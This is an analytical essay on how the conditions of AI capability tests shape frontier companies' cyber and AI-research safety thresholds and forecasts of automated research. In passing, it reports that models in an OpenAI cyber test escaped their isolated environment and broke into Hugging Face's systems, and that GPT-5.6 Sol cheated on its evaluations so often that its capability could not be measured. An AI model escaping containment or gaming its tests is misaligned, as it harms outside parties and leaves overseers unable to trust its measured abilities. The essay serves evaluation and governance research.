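In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cyber capability because it couldn't rule out the danger. The model was the first to reach the minimum scores OpenAI had set on three tests, which are necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as High. On simulated network attacks, it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts in 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on a harder set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them.

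OpenAI was less generous when it tested research ability. It ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a strong mid-career research engineer. One of the two tests asked the model to diagnose 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and scored a single attempt at each. A company facing such a problem would surely let its agent try more than once.

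The cyber decision disrupted some ordinary programmers' work. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model, and sometimes rerouted legitimate requests too. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic, but Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, counted dozens of user-reported cases. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for cyber defence work.

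The decision also led to a legal dispute. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which it must follow under California law. The group argued that a High cyber rating required further safeguards against the model itself going rogue. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability.

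Whoever was right, OpenAI would probably have avoided this complaint if it had rated the model below High. Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks discourage them from ignoring a high rating, but also give them a reason not to assign one. A regulator could reduce that incentive by treating a precautionary rating more leniently than a failure to test.

### Harm caused by the tests

A generous test can do damage even if the company interprets the result correctly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS notes that other frontier models have also escaped from controlled cyber tests.

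State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that its products posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states, and said they intended to take decisive action. They objected that OpenAI had run the test without the monitors that normally stop a model from pursuing risky cyber activity. Testers remove such safeguards because a refusal can hide an ability, but this also removes a layer of protection if containment fails. Giving agents more time, more tools or more copies of themselves can also raise the risk.

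The decision rule can include this cost. Let T be the extra expected harm from running one generous test instead of a realistic one. For the 1,000 models in the example, the generous test is better only if

25 × L > 270 × C + 1,000 × T

If T is a tenth of C, the break-even ratio rises from 10.8 to 14.8. T is a small average over rare but serious accidents, so a company that has never had one can easily assume T is zero.

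A test that copies a company's working conditions can be dangerous, because it may give the agent real code, real credentials and a connection to other systems. CSIS argues that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce settings such as classified networks or advanced laboratories, and that evaluators should disclose the resulting limits. When testing research ability, evaluators can often protect outsiders by isolating the machine, while still giving the agent what matters most for research, including plenty of processors and attempts and copies of the papers and software it needs.

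### How the ratio depends on the response

No single ratio of L to C applies to research ability, because both depend on what the company does when a model crosses the threshold. A stronger response is more burdensome if the alarm is false, but it also prevents more harm if it is real. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* recommends designing capability thresholds together with their safety measures, so that the estimated risk stays below a chosen limit.

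The following costs are invented, in arbitrary units. The last column applies the two tests from the earlier example.

| Response to an alarm | C | L | Act if the probability of danger exceeds | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission further tests | 1 | 30 | 3% | Generous |
| Add security controls and monitoring | 5 | 100 | 5% | Generous |
| Bar the model from the company's own research | 50 | 200 | 20% | Realistic |
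| Stop training stronger models | 250 | 250 | 50% | Neither is enough |

In the last row, even a model that the realistic test flags has only a 44 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the company would need more evidence before it stopped training. This pattern depends on the assumption that C rises faster than L as the response becomes stronger. Someone who thinks that runaway AI research could cause human extinction would set L far higher in the last two rows. If L were more than 108 times C, then under the rule, the company would stop training even after a model had passed the generous test. Agreeing on test conditions won't settle the matter for people who disagree about L by that much.

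The three precautionary decisions belong in the second row. Anthropic and OpenAI added monitoring and other safeguards, and still released the models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company began preparing the protections when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need them. A false alarm does less harm once the safeguards exist, so a company that builds them early can more readily use a generous test.

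## Which setting suits safety thresholds

A company's safety policy links stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, and the right test conditions depend on what a threshold measures. The AI research thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure three things: a model's ability, the replacement of research staff, and the speed of AI progress.

### The thresholds of three companies

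Anthropic's current threshold is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI set its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company and level | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | Models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Replacement |
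| Anthropic, second route | AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research | Speed |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | An agent outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Ability or speed |
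| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost | Replacement |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed |

Two companies with the same rate of progress could reach opposite conclusions because their thresholds differ. A company that improves its models twice as fast as before could meet Anthropic's speed condition but would fall far short of OpenAI's, which requires five times the 2024 rate of progress. Google DeepMind's condition doesn't specify a number. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, Google DeepMind listed both of its levels as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

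OpenAI's High level is harder to classify than the others. The framework defines the level by how much the model helps OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI described it in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex as matching a strong mid-career research engineer. A model could match such an engineer at debugging and still help little if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for processors.

Anthropic's second route, which it calls "dramatic acceleration", has the most detailed definition. It has four parts:

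- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The new rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- Automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, more processors or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

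The second part guards against an unusually slow starting period, which would make ordinary progress look like an acceleration. The third part doesn't require AI to double the rate by itself. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the company has met the condition, even though AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of only 1.8.

### Different thresholds need different tests

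Safety thresholds based on a model's ability should be tested under generous conditions. If a model can outperform human research scientists under conditions that the company's engineers could arrange, the engineers will probably arrange them eventually. The tester should therefore give the model at least as much computation, time and skilled elicitation as the engineers could.

For a replacement threshold, the cost limit determines how generous the tester should be. Redwood Research has estimated that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost. At that price, Anthropic's limit of five times the human cost would allow roughly 170 times as much model use on each task, and Google DeepMind's limit, which equals the human cost, would allow about 33 times as much. Experiments cost extra, but a test with a single attempt per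 task still allows far less spending than either limit.

The tester should be much less generous with human help. If models have replaced all the researchers, none is left to choose the best of 100 attempts or rescue a run that has gone wrong. A suitable test would allow many attempts but have a program or another model choose among them.

Ruling out full replacement is easier than establishing it. If a model keeps failing at one essential job, such as deciding which expensive experiment to run, it can't replace the whole staff, however well it does the other jobs. The two rejected papers in the Princeton team's shadow evaluations are this kind of evidence against full replacement. The agents' $3,000 reasoning budgets were probably far below five times the cost of a human-written paper, but neither Claude agent used all the computation it had. To establish replacement, a company would have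 to see models do the full range of research work for months without rescue.

No test of a single model can measure a speed threshold. Anthropic illustrates the required speed with a company that normally triples both its training computation and its algorithmic efficiency each year, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computation. To double its rate of progress, the company has to fit two years of such gains into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

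If training computation still only triples, better algorithms have to supply a factor of 27 instead of 3. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that amounts to three years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic notes that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

A generous test can help rule out that a speed threshold has been crossed. If an agent can't do useful research work even with every advantage, AI is unlikely to have doubled the speed of research. But a near-perfect score is compatible with research running 1.3 times or three times as fast. The company then needs evidence from its own work, such as how quickly its models improve and what its staff now delegate to AI.

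### What the policies require of elicitation

Under OpenAI's framework, testers try to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could get out of the AI model. They use the settings that give the highest capability, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people may achieve in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. Testers therefore have to extrapolate from their own effort to that of the actors they are worried about.

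For research ability, those actors are mainly OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI scored a single attempt by GPT-5.3-Codex at each of 20 past research problems, which is a weak approximation of what those researchers could get from the model in a week.

Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar rule. To show that a model was below a threshold, testers needed enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers, and they had to test versions without safety training. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but its rules for risk reports set no minimum standard of elicitation. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It can therefore use evidence that no test provides, such as spending on agents, but outsiders have no standard for judging a test inadequate.

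Google DeepMind aims to test a model with the scaffolds and other additions that people are likely to build around it. It also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that a model gets closer scrutiny before it becomes dangerous.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting computation, scaffolds and tools or by fine-tuning, and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. Their elicitation must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model, and it must match the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools.

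The code thus requires test conditions to be both generous and realistic. These requirements may lead to quite different tests for biological weapons, since an attacker and an ordinary customer use a model differently. But when a company uses a model for its own AI research, the expected users are also the people most able to bring out the dangerous ability. A test that gives the agent much less to work with than the company's own engineers do therefore fails both requirements.

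### A staff survey in place of a test

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's research tests were close to saturation, meaning the model could do nearly everything in them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release a model with its existing protections if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but a saturated test can't show that a model is far enough away.

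The policy then changed. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. They call version 3.0, which took effect that February, the most significant update yet. It introduced regular risk reports, in which Anthropic argues its case from all the available evidence.

In the first of these reports, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The argument relied in part on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample and the questions, and also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

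One answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Fifteen say no and one doesn't reply, so the company has 15 negative answers, not 16. Even 15 unanimous answers leave considerable doubt. If 18 per cent of all staff thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

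METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release: its own evaluations, and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. Anthropic was therefore right about the risk but had not adequately shown it, and some of the supporting evidence did not exist when it had to decide whether to release the model.

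METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers. It also asked for more leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the effect appears in finished models.

### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said that progress had not doubled, but that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

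The report also covered a model that outsiders couldn't test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that seemed more powerful than Anthropic's best public one. Testing models only before public release would have given Anthropic no reason to assess this one. Version 3.4 requires the reports to cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier ones, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily.

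*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the August report's estimate, based on leading indicators, of acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it also believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace of progress.

In November, METR published a review based on the private version of the report. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed what it called the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should come well before the danger.

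According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below 2 was therefore accurate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. More precise arithmetic could not have settled whether they had, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any realistic margin of error.

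By October, the evidence of acceleration was stronger. In its wider assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared that assessment with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as thezvi reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

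### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant describing its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of its filing.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
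| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

The last version is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic says it based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes them as variants of one underlying model. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The model also did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers.

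Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the system card is about one model while the filing is about the direction of the company's research. Measuring a rate of progress requires comparing a series of models. Anthropic therefore couldn't learn whether progress would double by testing Mythos 5.2 alone, however generous the test conditions.

Outsiders can't check the determination. According to Zinner, Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

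The type of document may have affected the wording. Investors can sue a company that conceals a known risk in a share offering, so the company has a reason to declare a threshold met as soon as that seems likely. It has no such reason in a system card, where a similar statement could worry customers. These incentives don't make either judgement wrong, but they are another reason to want the evidence behind both.

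### How long evidence from real use takes

A hypothetical company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index. It now finishes a new model every two months, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The company wants to know whether its rate has doubled to 20 points a year or only risen to 15. Even if it knows the old rate exactly, it has to fit a line through several new scores to estimate the new rate.

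| Period covered | Models | 95% margin of error on the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | ± 10.5 points |
| 12 months | 7 | ± 4.4 points |
| 18 months | 10 | ± 2.6 points |

Suppose the true rate is 20 points and the fitted line shows exactly that. After six months, the range runs from 9.5 to 30.5, so the company can't rule out that the rate is unchanged. After a year, the range runs from 15.6 to 24.4, which only just excludes 15. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate.

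METR's estimate for Anthropic used about a year of faster progress, but its confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, still included values below and above a doubling. The company must also decide what caused the change, which a trend in scores can't show.

Leading indicators, such as the share of experiments that agents plan and run, can shorten the wait. But a company first has to learn how such an indicator relates to progress. If agents run half of the experiments, research might be much faster, or the agents might be running many experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

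### Acting after the tests saturate

A company could write harder tests, but they wouldn't stay useful for long. If time horizons double every four months, making tasks four times as long keeps a test useful for only another eight months, and someone has to spend weeks on each task to establish how long it takes a person. METR, which specialises in this work, has had the same difficulty. Drawing on METR's evaluations of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

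When a generous test saturates and can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, a better response would be to presume that the model has crossed it until other evidence shows otherwise. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 worked roughly this way, since a model needed stronger protections unless it was far enough from the threshold. Under version 3.4, the research threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, so a saturated test has no automatic effect and uncertainty can delay the response.

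This presumption would produce false alarms, so it suits responses that do little harm if the alarm is false. Several of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold meet that condition. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of security threats or misconduct, by people or by AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular checks of its models' behaviour, and better internal attacks on its own safeguards. A company would want most of these measures even if its progress had accelerated 1.6-fold instead of twofold.

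Stopping development is a much more drastic step, and Anthropic commits to delaying as needed only if it has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the research threshold, and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A saturated test is not enough evidence for that decision, so the company should also look at how the model performs in real research.

The different kinds of threshold could therefore work in sequence. A company could start its logging and security work when a generous test no longer rules out a dangerous level of ability. It could restrict what agents may do without approval when realistic tests show that they can complete whole research projects. It could reserve its strongest safeguards for when it measures or confidently forecasts a doubling of progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured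 thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

A company needs forecasts to act on a speed threshold before the models that cross it exist, so Anthropic was right to include what it expects as well as what it observes. But a company can adjust a private forecast to reach the answer it prefers. It could prevent this by giving an outside reviewer its forecast for each new model before training begins, including the model's score and AI's contribution. The reviewer could later publish how accurate the forecasts were without revealing how the company trained the model.

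Version 3.4 already provides for outside review. Reviewers see a nearly complete risk report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The review is compulsory if the report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold. Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that helps govern the company, asks for one. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build, but judges that Mythos 5.2 has not met it, so it is unclear whether a report on its current models would need a review without a request from the trust. Anthropic could resolve the doubt by commissioning one anyway and giving the reviewers the forecasts behind its determination.

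## Test conditions behind forecasts of automated research

Anthropic declared its research threshold met because of models it had not yet built, so its decision depended on a forecast. Forecasters outside AI companies have much less data, and many of them start from public test results. Test conditions affect every step of their forecasts, from extending the trend in a test score, to deciding what score would amount to automated research, to adding time for the parts of the job that the test leaves out.

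### From a score to a date

The formula for timing a company's next test also gives a forecast date. If L is the best model's time horizon, d the doubling time in months and R the horizon at which research counts as automated, then with steady growth

wait = d × log₂(R / L)

The best-known forecast of this kind, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The forecast estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", defined as a system that matches the company's best engineer on any coding task and works 30 times as fast. With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company would also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers. The definition does not require the system to choose which experiments to run.

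Jurkovic and Lifland started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central estimate of R was 1.5 months of human work and Lifland's was 10 years, so the formula gives a wait of about 45 months for Jurkovic and 73 months for Lifland.

Both also thought it quite likely that growth would speed up, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. In that case even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 45 months (4.5/0.1), and the two waits fall to 29 and 37 months. Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but meeting it takes only eight months longer. A forecaster who expects this kind of growth therefore needs only a rough estimate of R, but good evidence for the 10 per cent.

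Lifland's 10-year horizon requirement already included an adjustment for test conditions. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of only about six months on real work, measured by how long the best people take when they have strong incentives. METR's tasks are tidier and the people it times are slower, so Lifland multiplied the requirement by 20 to convert it to METR's scale. At a doubling time of 4.5 months, this adds 19 months to the forecast.

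### Adding time for what the test leaves out

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. They fitted a curve to past record scores and projected that agents would reach a score of 1.5 on five of the tasks in 2026. They thought the best human could achieve roughly this score in eight hours. The record scores came from a generous setting, in which a scorer picked the best of several attempts within a total budget of 16 hours.

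They then listed the differences between an agent with that score and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch's forecasters made their own estimates.

| What the agent still has to learn or improve | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
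| Work without tests or other outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, although the sum of medians only roughly approximates the median of the sum. These estimates affected the forecast far more than exactly when agents would reach 1.5 did.

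The third row corrects directly for the generous setting. Jurkovic guessed that picking the best attempt was equivalent to four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench, and that this was about a third of the full benefit of a scorer, which would make the gap 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic expected agents that could handle very long projects to have already closed about half of that gap, and settled on a median of 3 months with a range up to 18.

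Jurkovic also looked at METR's results on "messier" tasks, which have less clear feedback and more of the complications of real work. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best success rate on the messier half lagged the tidier half by 15 months. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. Both lags are longer than the median of 3 months, which suggests that the correction was too small.

Lifland and Jurkovic say they relied on intuitive judgement. They also made mistakes in the calculation, including a bug in their code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The bug changed the median by about nine months. Other people could find faults because the assumptions and code were public. After such feedback in May 2025, Lifland moved the first method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the second's from December 2028 to March 2030.

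### The 2026 revision

The group behind *AI 2027* later built a more detailed model and changed the milestone it forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

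Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80 per cent horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In the simple formula, the shorter doubling time matters more. Starting from a horizon of one hour, reaching three years of work takes 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 months at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months.

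The doubling time was shorter partly because METR had changed its set of tasks. The choice of test tasks therefore helped bring forward a forecast of automated coding.

The project's model also allows doublings to get faster or slower over time. According to METR (2026), changing this one assumption can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity and proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. Better test conditions would do little to narrow the range, because there is hardly any data yet on growth at horizons of months or years.

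### The conditions behind a time horizon

*AI 2027*'s first method and the 2026 revision both relied on METR's time horizons, which come from the following conditions.

| Condition | In METR's tests | In company research |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A simple loop of actions and results (ReAct), or one that proposes and rates several actions at each step (Triframe) | A coding agent tuned to the model |
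| Token budget | Fixed: 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in one comparison | Whatever the company will pay for |
| Tools | Mainly Python and a command line | The company's own software and records |
| Scoring | A program | Colleagues' judgement, or later results |
| Scarce resources | Rarely an issue | Processors and staff time are always short |
| Mistakes | Rarely costly | One error can spoil a large training run |
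| Other people and agents | None | Staff who help, interrupt and change the goal |

METR rates its tasks on 16 signs of messiness. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that tasks in the original study averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while METR put writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

The required success rate also makes a large difference. In METR's original results, as listed by a forum user called tdko, GPT-5's horizon falls from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 25 minutes when the required success rate is 80 per cent. The first figure is 5.5 times the second, so a forecaster who uses the wrong one is off by 10 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

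Both figures come from one fitted curve. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the horizon at success rate p is

h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.81, which would put its 90 per cent horizon at 9 minutes. That figure is unreliable because, as METR explains, the curve has too few parameters to fit its upper end separately. Better performance on very hard tasks can lower the 80 per cent horizon. To measure a 99 per cent horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. If errors made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, every model's 99 per cent horizon would come out as zero.

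The gap between 50 and 90 per cent time horizons can also be far wider than it was for GPT-5. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50 per cent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but 90 per cent horizons of only hours or days. Which figure is relevant to a company depends on whether it can check and repeat the work.

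### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring decisions can matter even more than the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests unusually often, and METR (2026) got three very different estimates of the model's 50 per cent horizon, depending on how it treated the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
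| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the test's reliable range |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

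A forecaster who started from 270 hours instead of 11.3 would expect automation 18 months sooner, assuming a doubling time of four months. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a forecast of useful research, since a company gains nothing from an agent that extracts the answer to a test. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low.

The standard method can also distort the trend. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats. If the next model has the same skill but cheats half as often, its horizon will rise, and the graph will show progress in research ability when only the model's behaviour has improved. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks for both old and new models.

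### Errors in the level and in the slope

If a test's conditions multiply every model's horizon by r, the trend keeps its slope but is too high throughout. The forecast date is then too early by

d × log₂ r

The next table applies this to a generous setting that quadruples every horizon, and to three differences reported in the evidence so far. The third row uses METR's finding that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers.

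| Difference in the level | Factor | Shift if horizons double every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous setting | 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| GPT-5 at 50% instead of 80% success | 5.5 | 10 months | 17 months |
| Contractors' times instead of maintainers' | 5 to 18 | 9 to 17 months | 16 to 29 months |
| Sol's cheating as success instead of failure | 24 | 18 months | 32 months |

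These shifts matter to a company planning its safeguards, but an error in the trend's slope would move the forecast much more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. Models would then reach a horizon of one month of work 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

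Test conditions that become more generous each year lead forecasters to overestimate how fast models are improving. Suppose models' time horizons really grow eightfold a year, which is a doubling every 4 months. If evaluators also adopt better scaffolds and larger budgets that add a factor of 1.5 each year, measured horizons grow twelvefold and seem to double every 3.35 months. A forecaster who needs ten more doublings then predicts 33.5 months instead of 40. With twenty doublings to go, the error doubles to 13 months, whereas conditions that were equally generous every year would shift the forecast by a fixed amount.

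In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The change raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55 per cent and lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the full trend since 2019 hardly changed. The shorter doubling time brings a forecast that spans ten doublings forward by about 11 months. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, but considered the new set better overall.

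Errors in the human completion times could also distort the trend. METR had measured these times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If the estimates were twice the true times for long tasks but correct for short ones, the newest models would seem twice as capable as they are and the old ones would not, so progress would look faster than it is. Underestimating the times for long tasks would make progress look slower.

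### The critics' case and the reply

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks this result deserved the attention that the headline graph received. Many of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data. Of the 35 task families Witkin could check, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks.

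Witkin's harshest criticism is of the times METR recorded for humans. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people in its own professional network. It also paid them by the hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. But Witkin reports that they could also earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

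In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis object to the time scale itself. The time a task takes a person depends on its length, the person's knowledge, the available tools and much else. They think one could probably assemble one set of counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, with GPT-4 succeeding half the time on both. GPT-4's position on the graph would then be arbitrary, and they conclude that nobody can use the graph to make meaningful predictions.

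METR replies that the trend can be sound even if none of the individual points are accurate. All the models face the same tasks, so a set that happens to be easy for AI raises all their time horizons. METR says that the slope was the most important result, and that it made little sense to care whether one model was 10 or 20 per cent ahead of another.

This is a good answer to Marcus and Davis. Their two imaginary sets differ by a factor of 40, which would move a forecast by 21 months at a four-month doubling time. That is a serious error, but the forecast is still informative if both sets show the same growth. METR has found differences this large, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software, but says on its page of current results that the trends in other fields were similarly exponential. The original study also found similar trends on messier and tidier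 tasks, although scores were lower on the messier ones.

The reply doesn't cover errors that change over time, which can still distort a forecast. If newer models have seen more of the public solutions, memorisation makes the trend too steep. METR uses only successful human attempts, which may have the opposite effect. Leaving out people who fail at long tasks makes those tasks look shorter and newer models look weaker than they are. Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases.

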